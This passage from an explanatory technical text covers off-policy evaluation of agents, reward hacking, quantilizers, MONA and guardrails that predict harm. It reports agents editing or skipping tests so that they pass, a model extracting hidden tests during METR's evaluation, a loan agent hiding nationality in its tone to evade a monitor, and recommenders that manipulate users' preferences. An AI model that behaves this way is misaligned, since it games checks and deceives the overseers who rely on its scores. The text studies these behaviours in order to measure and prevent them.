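$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{5\times 90 + 1.25\times 160}{1000} = 0.65.$$

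This is the true rate, although only 50% of the logged runs that began this way succeeded. The cost is precision, which the *effective sample size* measures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{100\times 5^2 + 400\times 1.25^2} = 320.$$

The 1,000 logged runs therefore give roughly as precise an estimate as 320 live runs of the new policy, if the engineer divides by the total weight instead of n. Either divisor gives 65% here, because the weights add up to 1,000. But dividing by the total weight cuts the standard error from about 4.6 points to 2.4 and adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

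Importance weighting is right on average if four conditions hold.

- The engineer knows how likely the logging policy was to take each action.
- The logging policy sometimes took every action that the new policy would take.
- No hidden confounder influenced both the actions and the outcomes. None of the estimators in this section removes confounding.
- The engineer chose the new policy without using these outcomes. Otherwise the optimizer's curse inflates this estimate too.

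### Why long runs defeat the weights

In the example, only the first action changes, so every later ratio is 1 and the weights stay small however long the runs are. If the new policy differs at every step, the ratios multiply. Suppose it always takes one particular action at each step, and the logging policy takes that action half the time. After 20 steps, about one run in a million still matches (1/2²⁰), and that run gets a weight of about a million. A log of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no match, so the estimate will be 0.

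The effective sample shrinks less when the old and new policies are more similar. If the old policy chooses each of two actions 50% of the time at every step, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the effective sample is about 46% of the log after 20 steps and 2% after 100.

Dividing the weighted sum of successes by the total weight keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and engineers can also cap the largest weights, but neither change makes up for runs missing from the log. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model systems on 4,961 prompts, using single responses rather than agent runs. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about as well as guessing.

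Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. It doesn't show whether the log contains the kind of output that the new system produces. Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error that depends on this coverage:

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}$$

Here α is the share of the new agent's runs that are of a given kind, β is the share of logged runs of that kind, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of their outcomes. Suppose 90% of the new agent's runs are of a kind that makes up 1% of a 1,000-run log, and half of such runs succeed. The standard error is then at least 14 percentage points.

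The probabilities can also be unreliable. When Landesberg and Narayan evaluated a clone of the logging system, every weight should have been 1, but the probabilities they recomputed from the text gave an effective sample size of only 26% of the actual size.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation*, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, avoids weights. It trains a network by temporal-difference learning, averaging over the actions the new policy would take next:

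$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\Big(r + \sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{new}}(a'\mid h')\,\bar Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\Big)^2\Big]$$

As before, r is 1 if the step reached the goal, the bar marks the target network, and the sum is 0 once the run has ended. The estimated success rate is the average score at the start of a run:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h_{i,0})\,\hat Q(h_{i,0},a)$$

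This method doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, and it can combine parts of different runs when no single run matches the new policy. But it assumes that the network is accurate for the histories and actions the new policy will encounter. Where coverage is poor, we can't use the log to check this.

*State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) calls fitted Q evaluation one of the more successful methods, but its results vary. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks. The correlation between these scores and the policies' true returns averaged 0.01, or 0.37 with an added penalty for overestimation.

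### The doubly robust combination

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h_i)\,\hat Q(h_i,a) + w_i\big(y_i - \hat Q(h_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The second term measures the model's errors on logged runs and reweights them to match the new policy. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the logging probabilities are right, provided the log covers the actions the new policy would take and there is no hidden confounding.

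The table shows estimates from the bug-fixing log of how often an agent would succeed if it always reproduced the bug first. The true rate is 65%. The wrong weights are calculated as if the logged agent had reproduced half the bugs at each level of difficulty, so every matching run gets a weight of 2.

| Outcome model | Model alone | Doubly robust, correct weights | Doubly robust, wrong weights |
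|---|---|---|---|
| Uses difficulty | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Ignores difficulty | 50% | 65% | 50% |

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of decisions. It then adds a correction at every step:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(h_{i,0}) + \sum_t w_{i,0:t}\big(r_{i,t} + \hat V(h_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(h_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

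The weight w at step t is the product of the ratios up to that step, so it can still become extremely large in long runs. A good model makes the corrections small, but it doesn't help much when the weights are that large.

### Gains that exist only in the model

Many published studies rely on the model alone. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model, used it to optimise a decision, and reported the improvement. The researchers narrowed the candidates with a keyword search and a language model, then confirmed 55 by reading them. All but two of the 55 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the policy. Only nine of the 53 that relied on a model reported confidence intervals, and none of those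 intervals accounted for the optimisation.

Twenty-five of the 53 papers cited the model's accuracy to support their estimates, and seven cited its calibration. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Bastani and colleagues show that all of these safeguards can fail at the same time.

One of their examples can be adapted to a robot gripper whose success rate rises steadily with its force, reaches 100% at 99% of full force, and then drops to zero at full force because the object breaks. A straight line through the origin fits this well, with a mean squared error of 0.003. The line predicts 99.5% success at full force, so the optimiser chooses full force and the gripper always fails. Unlimited random trials wouldn't change the line, and a second line fitted to separate data would give the same wrong prediction.

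A more flexible model can fail because of regularisation, which keeps it from fitting noise. Suppose nearly all refugees in a log went to city B, and language skill affects employment equally everywhere. The log then contains little evidence about the effect of skill in city A. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect equally between a coefficient for skill in all cities and one for skill in city B alone. It therefore underestimates how much poor language skills reduce employment in A, and a policy based on it sends people with poor skills there for a benefit that doesn't exist. An evaluation model trained in the same way on different refugees would predict the same false benefit.

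Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations to see how large such errors can be. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise overall employment. They trained models on 33,000 refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 more. With boosted decision trees, the model-based estimate was a gain of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of refugee assignment. The other two types of model gave smaller false gains. Importance weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful.

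The simulation shows that the method can estimate large gains where none exist, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the real assignments from a 2018 study by some of the same researchers. The observed employment rate was 33.7%.

| Estimator | Estimated gain, in points | 95% interval |
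|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2 | Not given |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |

The three estimates are similar, which is some evidence against a large false gain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their model underestimate the differences between locations, the opposite of the effect in Bastani and colleagues' example. But both intervals include zero. Combining small locations gave larger estimates whose intervals excluded zero, while importance weighting on newer data gave a gain of 4.3 points with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The gain may well be real, but these data can't determine its size.

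### Simulating a language agent's runs

ADWM, the method in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), replaces the weights with a world model.

1. Train a network on the log to convert each observation into 64 numbers and to predict the next observation in that form. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages.
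2. Train an adapter that converts those numbers into inputs the new agent's language model can read.
3. Start from a logged observation, let the new agent choose an action, predict the next observation, and repeat until the model predicts that the run has ended.
4. Predict the reward, and average it over 32 or 64 simulated runs.

ADWM also steers the predicted observations towards ones that make the new agent's later actions more likely. This is hard to justify, because a real web page doesn't depend on what the agent will do next. The paper's argument for steering multiplies the logged runs' probabilities by the new policy's without dividing by the old policy's. If the old policy chose between two actions 80–20 and the new one chooses 50–50, the result is 80–20 instead of 50–50. Still, removing the steering lowered the rank correlation on WebShop, the simulated store, from 0.90 to 0.30 in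 a single test.

The main tests covered six settings from WebShop, ALFWorld, a science game and a question-answering task. Liu and colleagues made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared each estimator's ranking with the ranking from live runs.

| Estimator | Average rank correlation | Range over six settings |
|---|---|---|
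| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Importance weighting, divided by total weight | 0.48 | 0 to 0.97 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.82 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 to 0.21 |

The weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate of a score between 0 and 1 reached about 6 × 10²⁰. Fitted Q evaluation was handicapped because the language models don't list a probability for every action. It therefore assumed that the agent would take the highest-scoring action, regardless of what the agent actually did.

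ADWM's lead is less impressive than it looks, because an estimator can do well on this test just by predicting that more random actions lead to worse results. An earlier version of the fitted Q baseline, which Liu and colleagues later corrected, had a correlation of about 0.9 in every setting for this reason. Five of the six settings also have only five agent versions to rank. For one ALFWorld agent, ADWM's correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across random seeds. One setting pooled versions of two different agents, but most of the variation there probably came from the random actions.

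The estimated success rates were also far too high. These are the results for that ALFWorld agent.

| Random actions | Real success rate | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.8% |

Only 5.8% of the logged runs succeeded, so using the log's own success rate as the estimate would have been more accurate for every version. Liu and colleagues claim only that ADWM can rank agents, and they suggest testing the highest-ranked ones in a small number of live runs. That is sensible if the candidates differ greatly, but the evidence doesn't show that ADWM can choose between two good agents with different strengths.

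### When to run a small live trial

A live trial is usually better when it can safely include more runs than the log's effective sample size. One hundred live runs estimate a success rate with a standard error of at most 5 points, and they require neither logging probabilities nor a model of the environment. For a coding agent in a sealed test environment, running them often takes less work than building a reliable estimator. The old log is still useful for comparison if its tasks are of the same kind. For example, if it gives the old agent's success rate as 59% and the new agent succeeds 69% of the time, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 95 live runs.

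Sometimes a new system is easy to run but its output takes a lot of work to judge. Landesberg and Narayan generated new responses and scored them with a language model, which they had calibrated on a small set of trusted labels. This ranked 94% of pairs correctly, and adding the logged responses through a doubly robust estimator didn't help. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead uses trusted labels on an older system's outputs to correct automatic scores of the new system's outputs, giving more weight to labelled outputs that are closer in meaning to the new ones. This avoids probability ratios, but it works only if outputs with similar meanings have similar scoring errors. That may not hold for code, where two patches that differ by one character can seem almost identical in meaning even though only one passes the tests.

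Logs are most valuable when a failed trial could injure someone or cause damage that can't be undone. In such cases, an engineer can design the new policy to differ from the old one in only one or two decisions, and choose actions there that the old policy sometimes took. This keeps the weights small, as in the bug-fixing example. If even the low end of the confidence interval is acceptable, a supervised trial can follow.

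## When the recorded goal differs from the intended one

An outcome model predicts the outcome label, which is usually a *proxy* for what people want. Passing tests are a proxy for a fixed bug, and a click is a proxy for an article worth reading. Engineers can reduce errors in the estimate with more data, fresh trials or cautious scores, but these methods don't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a good score in a way its designers would not want.

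### Forty runs that edited the tests

In another invented log, a coding agent made 1,000 attempts to fix bugs and could edit the test files each time. In 40 runs, it left the bug in place and changed the tests so that they would pass. It worked honestly in the other 960 runs, and 576 of those (60%) passed. Suppose that every honest pass was a real fix and that the bugs were equally hard in both groups, so there is no confounding. The outcome model then scores editing the tests at 1.00 and honest work at 0.60, and both scores are exactly right as predictions of the label.

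The table shows what happens when four new agents use this log in different ways.

| How the agent chooses | Edits the tests | Passes the tests | Fixes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all runs | 4% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Imitates only the runs that passed | 6.5% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Samples from the top-scoring 10% of runs | 40% | 76% | 36% |
| Takes the highest-scoring action | 100% | 100% | 0% |

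Of the 616 runs that passed, 40 (6.5%) had edited tests. Stronger selection raises the measured success rate but lowers the real one. The usual checks would miss this because they rely on the same label. Importance weighting would correctly estimate that the last agent passes the tests every time, and a live trial scored by those tests would show the same result.

Imitating successful runs looks fairly safe here after one round, but after ten rounds, each using new runs, the agent edits the tests 87% of the time.

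### Quantilizers

The agent in the third row is a *quantilizer*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them in proportion to how common they were originally. In the example, q is 0.1, so it keeps 100 runs, made up of the 40 with edited tests and 60 honest ones.

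The limit on how often it can choose a bad option follows from this definition. The kept options have a total probability of q under the logging policy. Dividing each one's probability by q makes them add up to 1, and every other option gets 0. (An option on the boundary may be only partly kept.) So for any option a,

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\log}(a)}{q}.$$

If c(a) is a harm that the label doesn't record, and c is never negative, then

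$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\log}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\log}}[c].$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much unrecorded harm as the logging policy. This bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds however misleading the score is. In the example, the quantilizer edits the tests 40% of the time, exactly ten times the base rate of 4%. With q = 0.5, it would edit them 8% of the time.

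The bound is useful only when the logging policy rarely does harm. It also weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule at every step. Keeping the top 10% at each of 20 steps could make a harmful run up to 10²⁰ times as common, so the bound gives no protection. To limit the increase over the whole run to a factor of ten, the agent would have to keep the top 89% at each step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

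The requirement that c is never negative matters too. Suppose a tenth of the logged runs each do 90 units of unrecorded harm, and the rest each do 10 units of unrecorded good. The average harm is zero, but if the harmful runs have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only those and does 90 units of harm every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if unrecorded effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

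Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human runs for each. Each agent received a flawed score. For example, a one-legged robot meant to hop forward got points for leaning forward. The agents that maximised these scores all exploited them, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the higher-scoring runs, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat ordinary imitation only on the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

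### Cheating in current agents' runs

Recent tests of language-model agents have produced many runs like the 40 in the example. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

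METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

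The estimated time horizon depends on how METR labels these runs. The last column applies the same three rules to the invented log.

| Label for cheating runs | METR's time horizon | 95% interval | Pass rate in the invented log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 57.6% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 60.0% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 61.6% |

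The rule makes little difference in the invented log, where cheating is rare. In METR's data, discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

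These were evaluation runs, but an engineer could easily collect similar ones as training data. An outcome model trained with the third rule would then learn to predict that looking for the hidden answer is very likely to complete a long task.

### Harms and influence that the label leaves out

A run can also reach its goal without cheating but cause damage along the way. If a coding agent fixes a bug but deletes a user's files, the tests still pass and the run is still labeled 1. Training on these labels does not push the outcome model to score this run below a harmless one, and the model will score it higher if deleting the files makes success more likely. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the harm, which requires someone to label the harm in logged runs.

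Harm is harder to label when the agent gradually changes the people whose reactions serve as labels. Researchers have studied this mainly in recommender systems, which choose articles or videos and learn from clicks.

Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. But if it annoys the reader enough to raise the chance of a click by 2 percentage points on each of the next 20 left-wing articles, it gains 0.4 clicks later. A model that accurately predicts total clicks will therefore score the right-wing article higher, because showing it makes the reader more partisan.

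Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found this strategy in a simulation. They used Q-learning to train a recommender to make 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of user. With a left-wing user, it first tested the user's tastes, then showed mostly right-wing articles despite their low click rate, and finally switched to left-wing ones. It manipulated every kind of user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarising effect into the simulated users, citing studies of social media. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can learn to exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

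They also explain why some proposed fixes for reward tampering, where an agent alters its own reward function, don't carry over to recommenders. Those fixes work only if what the agent tampers with doesn't affect what it observes next. But a reader's opinions affect their next click, and a recommender that ignored clicks couldn't learn what the reader likes. Rewarding the recommender according to a fixed model of the reader's tastes would remove its incentive to change them, but would serve readers badly if their interests changed for other reasons.

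Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used logged data to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. Their log had 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps each, produced by several recommenders. They trained a network on three quarters of the log to infer each user's preferences from past choices, then simulated how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

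The table shows users' total engagement with what they chose. The second column is based on the preferences they had when they made each choice, the third on their initial preferences, and the fourth on the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
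| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, trained on the model learned from the log | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Same, with the penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but users ended up with content they would not have valued at the start. The same happened when the recommender trained only on the model learned from the log, so manipulation doesn't require experiments on real users. The penalty prevented most of the shift but lowered engagement moderately.

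Carroll and colleagues simulated all these users and designed them so that manipulation would be rewarded. Using the penalty also requires deciding which preference changes are acceptable. They acknowledge that a system that tried to keep everyone's preferences exactly as they were would be undesirable too.

An outcome model for a language-model assistant could create a similar incentive if its label were, for example, whether the user came back the next day.

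### MONA: leaving future value to an overseer

In these examples, an early action earns credit for a reward that comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". A MONA agent maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which replaces the expected value of what follows:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(h,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(h')] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(h,a) + \text{approval}(h,a)$$

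The approval measures how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that will succeed later.

#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward for the second.

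In one experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. An agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

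In a loan-review task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone and almost never triggered the monitor. For a Welsh teacher, it praised the low ratio of debt to income, and for an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little income was left over. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

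On a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

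#### Limits and costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-editing example, an edit would earn no credit for a later pass, so the agent would make it only if the overseer approved. But if one command both edits the tests and submits the work, the agent gets the reward for passing in that same step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

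MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The MONA paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, arguing that people would probably notice and correct most reward hacking before it did serious damage.

The source of the approval matters most for anyone who has an outcome model. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used the result as the score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. An outcome model's score estimates much the same quantity, so using it as the approval would probably cause the same problem.

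Heath tested approval learned from recorded runs in the camera environment. One classifier predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one training run. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to hack it, so the result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

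### Are better labels enough?

When the labels in a fixed log record the wrong goal, correcting them is often the best first step. The agent that produced the runs was not trying to fool a checker that didn't exist yet, and engineers can take their time inspecting old runs.

In the test-editing example, the checker can be imperfect and still work. If it catches a fraction d of the 40 runs with edited tests and relabels them as failures, the score for editing falls to 1 − d. Honest work scores 0.60, so the agent chooses it once d exceeds 40%. On bugs that honest work fixes only 10% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 90% of the runs with edited tests.

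Relabelling the runs works better than discarding them. If the engineer discards the runs that the checker catches, any remaining runs with edited tests are still labelled as successes, so editing the tests keeps its score of 1.00. If the checker catches every run with edited tests, the log has no examples of editing left, and the model has to score it without data.

This calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish the caught runs from the missed ones. Suppose that the agent edited the test file in 30 of the 40 runs, and in the other 10 it changed a configuration file so that the failing tests were skipped. If the checker inspects only test files, it catches 75% of the cheating. But the outcome model scores the two actions separately, giving the test file edit 0 and the configuration change 1.00. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will then cheat every time by changing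 the configuration file, which the checker doesn't detect.

Repeated training has a similar effect. If the engineer keeps training the agent to imitate the runs labelled as successes and collecting new ones, the open edits disappear after one round, but after ten rounds 63% of runs contain hidden ones. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. METR is similarly concerned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

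The loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than the agent's evasion of its monitor suggests. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment does show that an agent can hide information where its monitor doesn't check, even if the monitor didn't cause it to.

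More detailed labels can also introduce new errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that models that score each step are often better at choosing among solutions to reasoning problems. But using these models as the reward in reinforcement learning can lead to severe reward hacking, because their scores are noisier.

Correcting labels also requires someone to recognise a bad run, which is possible when the agent has edited a test but much harder when it has slowly changed a reader's opinions. If some cheating is likely to go undetected, better labels work best when combined with a limit on selection. With the checker that misses the 10 hidden edits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cheat in 10% of runs, compared with 40% without the checker. An agent that used the same corrected labels but always took the highest-scoring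 action would cheat in 100% of runs.

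## Predicting harm in order to block actions

Engineers can also train an outcome model on labels that record harm instead of success. The model then estimates the probability that harm will follow an action. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a harm costs H and blocking a harmless action costs B. If an action has harm probability p, allowing it costs pH on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

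$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, an action should be blocked when its predicted probability of harm is above 0.01. This calculation assumes calibrated probabilities, which are hard to get when harm is rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

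| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Allowed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only about 8% of the detector's alarms are correct. Just 0.1% of actions are harmful, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones produces 11 false alarms for every harm caught. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the detector classifies 99.0% of actions correctly, while a guardrail that never blocks anything gets 99.9%.

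Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent just proposes something else, 11 needless revisions may be acceptable for each harm prevented. If a person has to review every alarm, they must read 1,089 reports to find 90 harms and may start approving actions without much thought. False alarms also add up over a run. If they are independent, a 1% rate per step interrupts 26% of harmless 30-step runs at least once.

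### Learning from logs with few harms

The log of a careful agent contains few harms to learn from. If 1 in 1,000 actions causes harm, a log of 10,000 actions contains about ten harms, possibly all of different kinds. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If an action causes harm 1% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 uses in a row will all be harmless. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless uses. Even then, the action may be more harmful than its record suggests if people approved it only when they knew it was safe.

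A working guardrail makes the next log less informative because blocked actions have no outcomes. Engineers can't tell from the log which blocks were needless, but they can have people judge a sample of the blocked actions or try some of them in a sealed copy of the environment.

### A cautious bound on harm

When data are scarce, several theories of the world may fit the log equally well but predict different risks for the same action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which member is right, the highest harm probability that any member gives is a safe upper limit. In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, so the method ignores the least plausible ones.

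The guardrail ranks theories by their posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. A theory stays in the cautious set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

In an invented example, an agent proposes deleting a folder.

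| Theory about the folder | Posterior | Chance of harm if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| It holds temporary files | 70% | 0.001 |
| It holds some useful settings | 25% | 0.02 |
| It holds the only copy of a customer's data | 5% | 0.6 |

The average risk is 0.036, so a guardrail that averages over theories and blocks above 0.05 allows the deletion. With α = 0.01, the cautious rule keeps all three theories, so its bound is 0.6 and it blocks the deletion. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory and its bound is 0.02, which is lower than the average risk. A poorly chosen α can therefore make the cautious rule less cautious than averaging.

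If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every step. This is because the true theory's posterior has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it never does, it stays above α, and the theory stays in the set.

The proof allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. But it requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a nonzero prior. Nobody can check this requirement for a coding agent or a household robot. Calculating the posteriors exactly would also be impossible for any realistic list.

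#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent is given ten yes-or-no features of each arm, but not which features raise the reward. Each feature that does adds 1 to the arm's average reward, and the actual reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps.

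With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths were rare but reward was low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes with less reward and more deaths.

The formal guarantee would not have applied at those intermediate values of α. All 1,024 possible combinations of features that give reward are equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005.

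Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps dies 93% of the time. To keep the total risk below 10%, it would have to stay below about 0.4% per step. A model that estimates the probability of harm by the end of the run avoids this problem if its continuation policy is the guarded agent, because its first estimate covers all the later steps. However, logs from before the guardrail existed reflect a different continuation policy.

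The method also partly protects against faulty labels. A log shows only whether someone recorded a harm. As long as the recording works, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well, so a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If interfering with the records is harmful under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block such interference even if it has never happened before.

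### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can influence the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 98% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a published forecast is above 50%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would then both be correct once published, but 98% has the lower expected Brier score (lower is better), 0.02 against 0.16. Training that rewards a predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore favour publishing 98%, which would raise the bank's chance of failing from 20% to 98%.

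Agents that forecast the outcomes of their own runs can have the same problem. If the reward for accurate forecasts also shapes an agent's actions, the agent can easily earn it by predicting failure and then failing every time.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no influence. It also suggests withholding forecasts that would affect events such as elections. In the bank example, the imagined world gives the harmless answer of 20%. In other cases, the answer could be wrong in the real world, where people do read the forecast.

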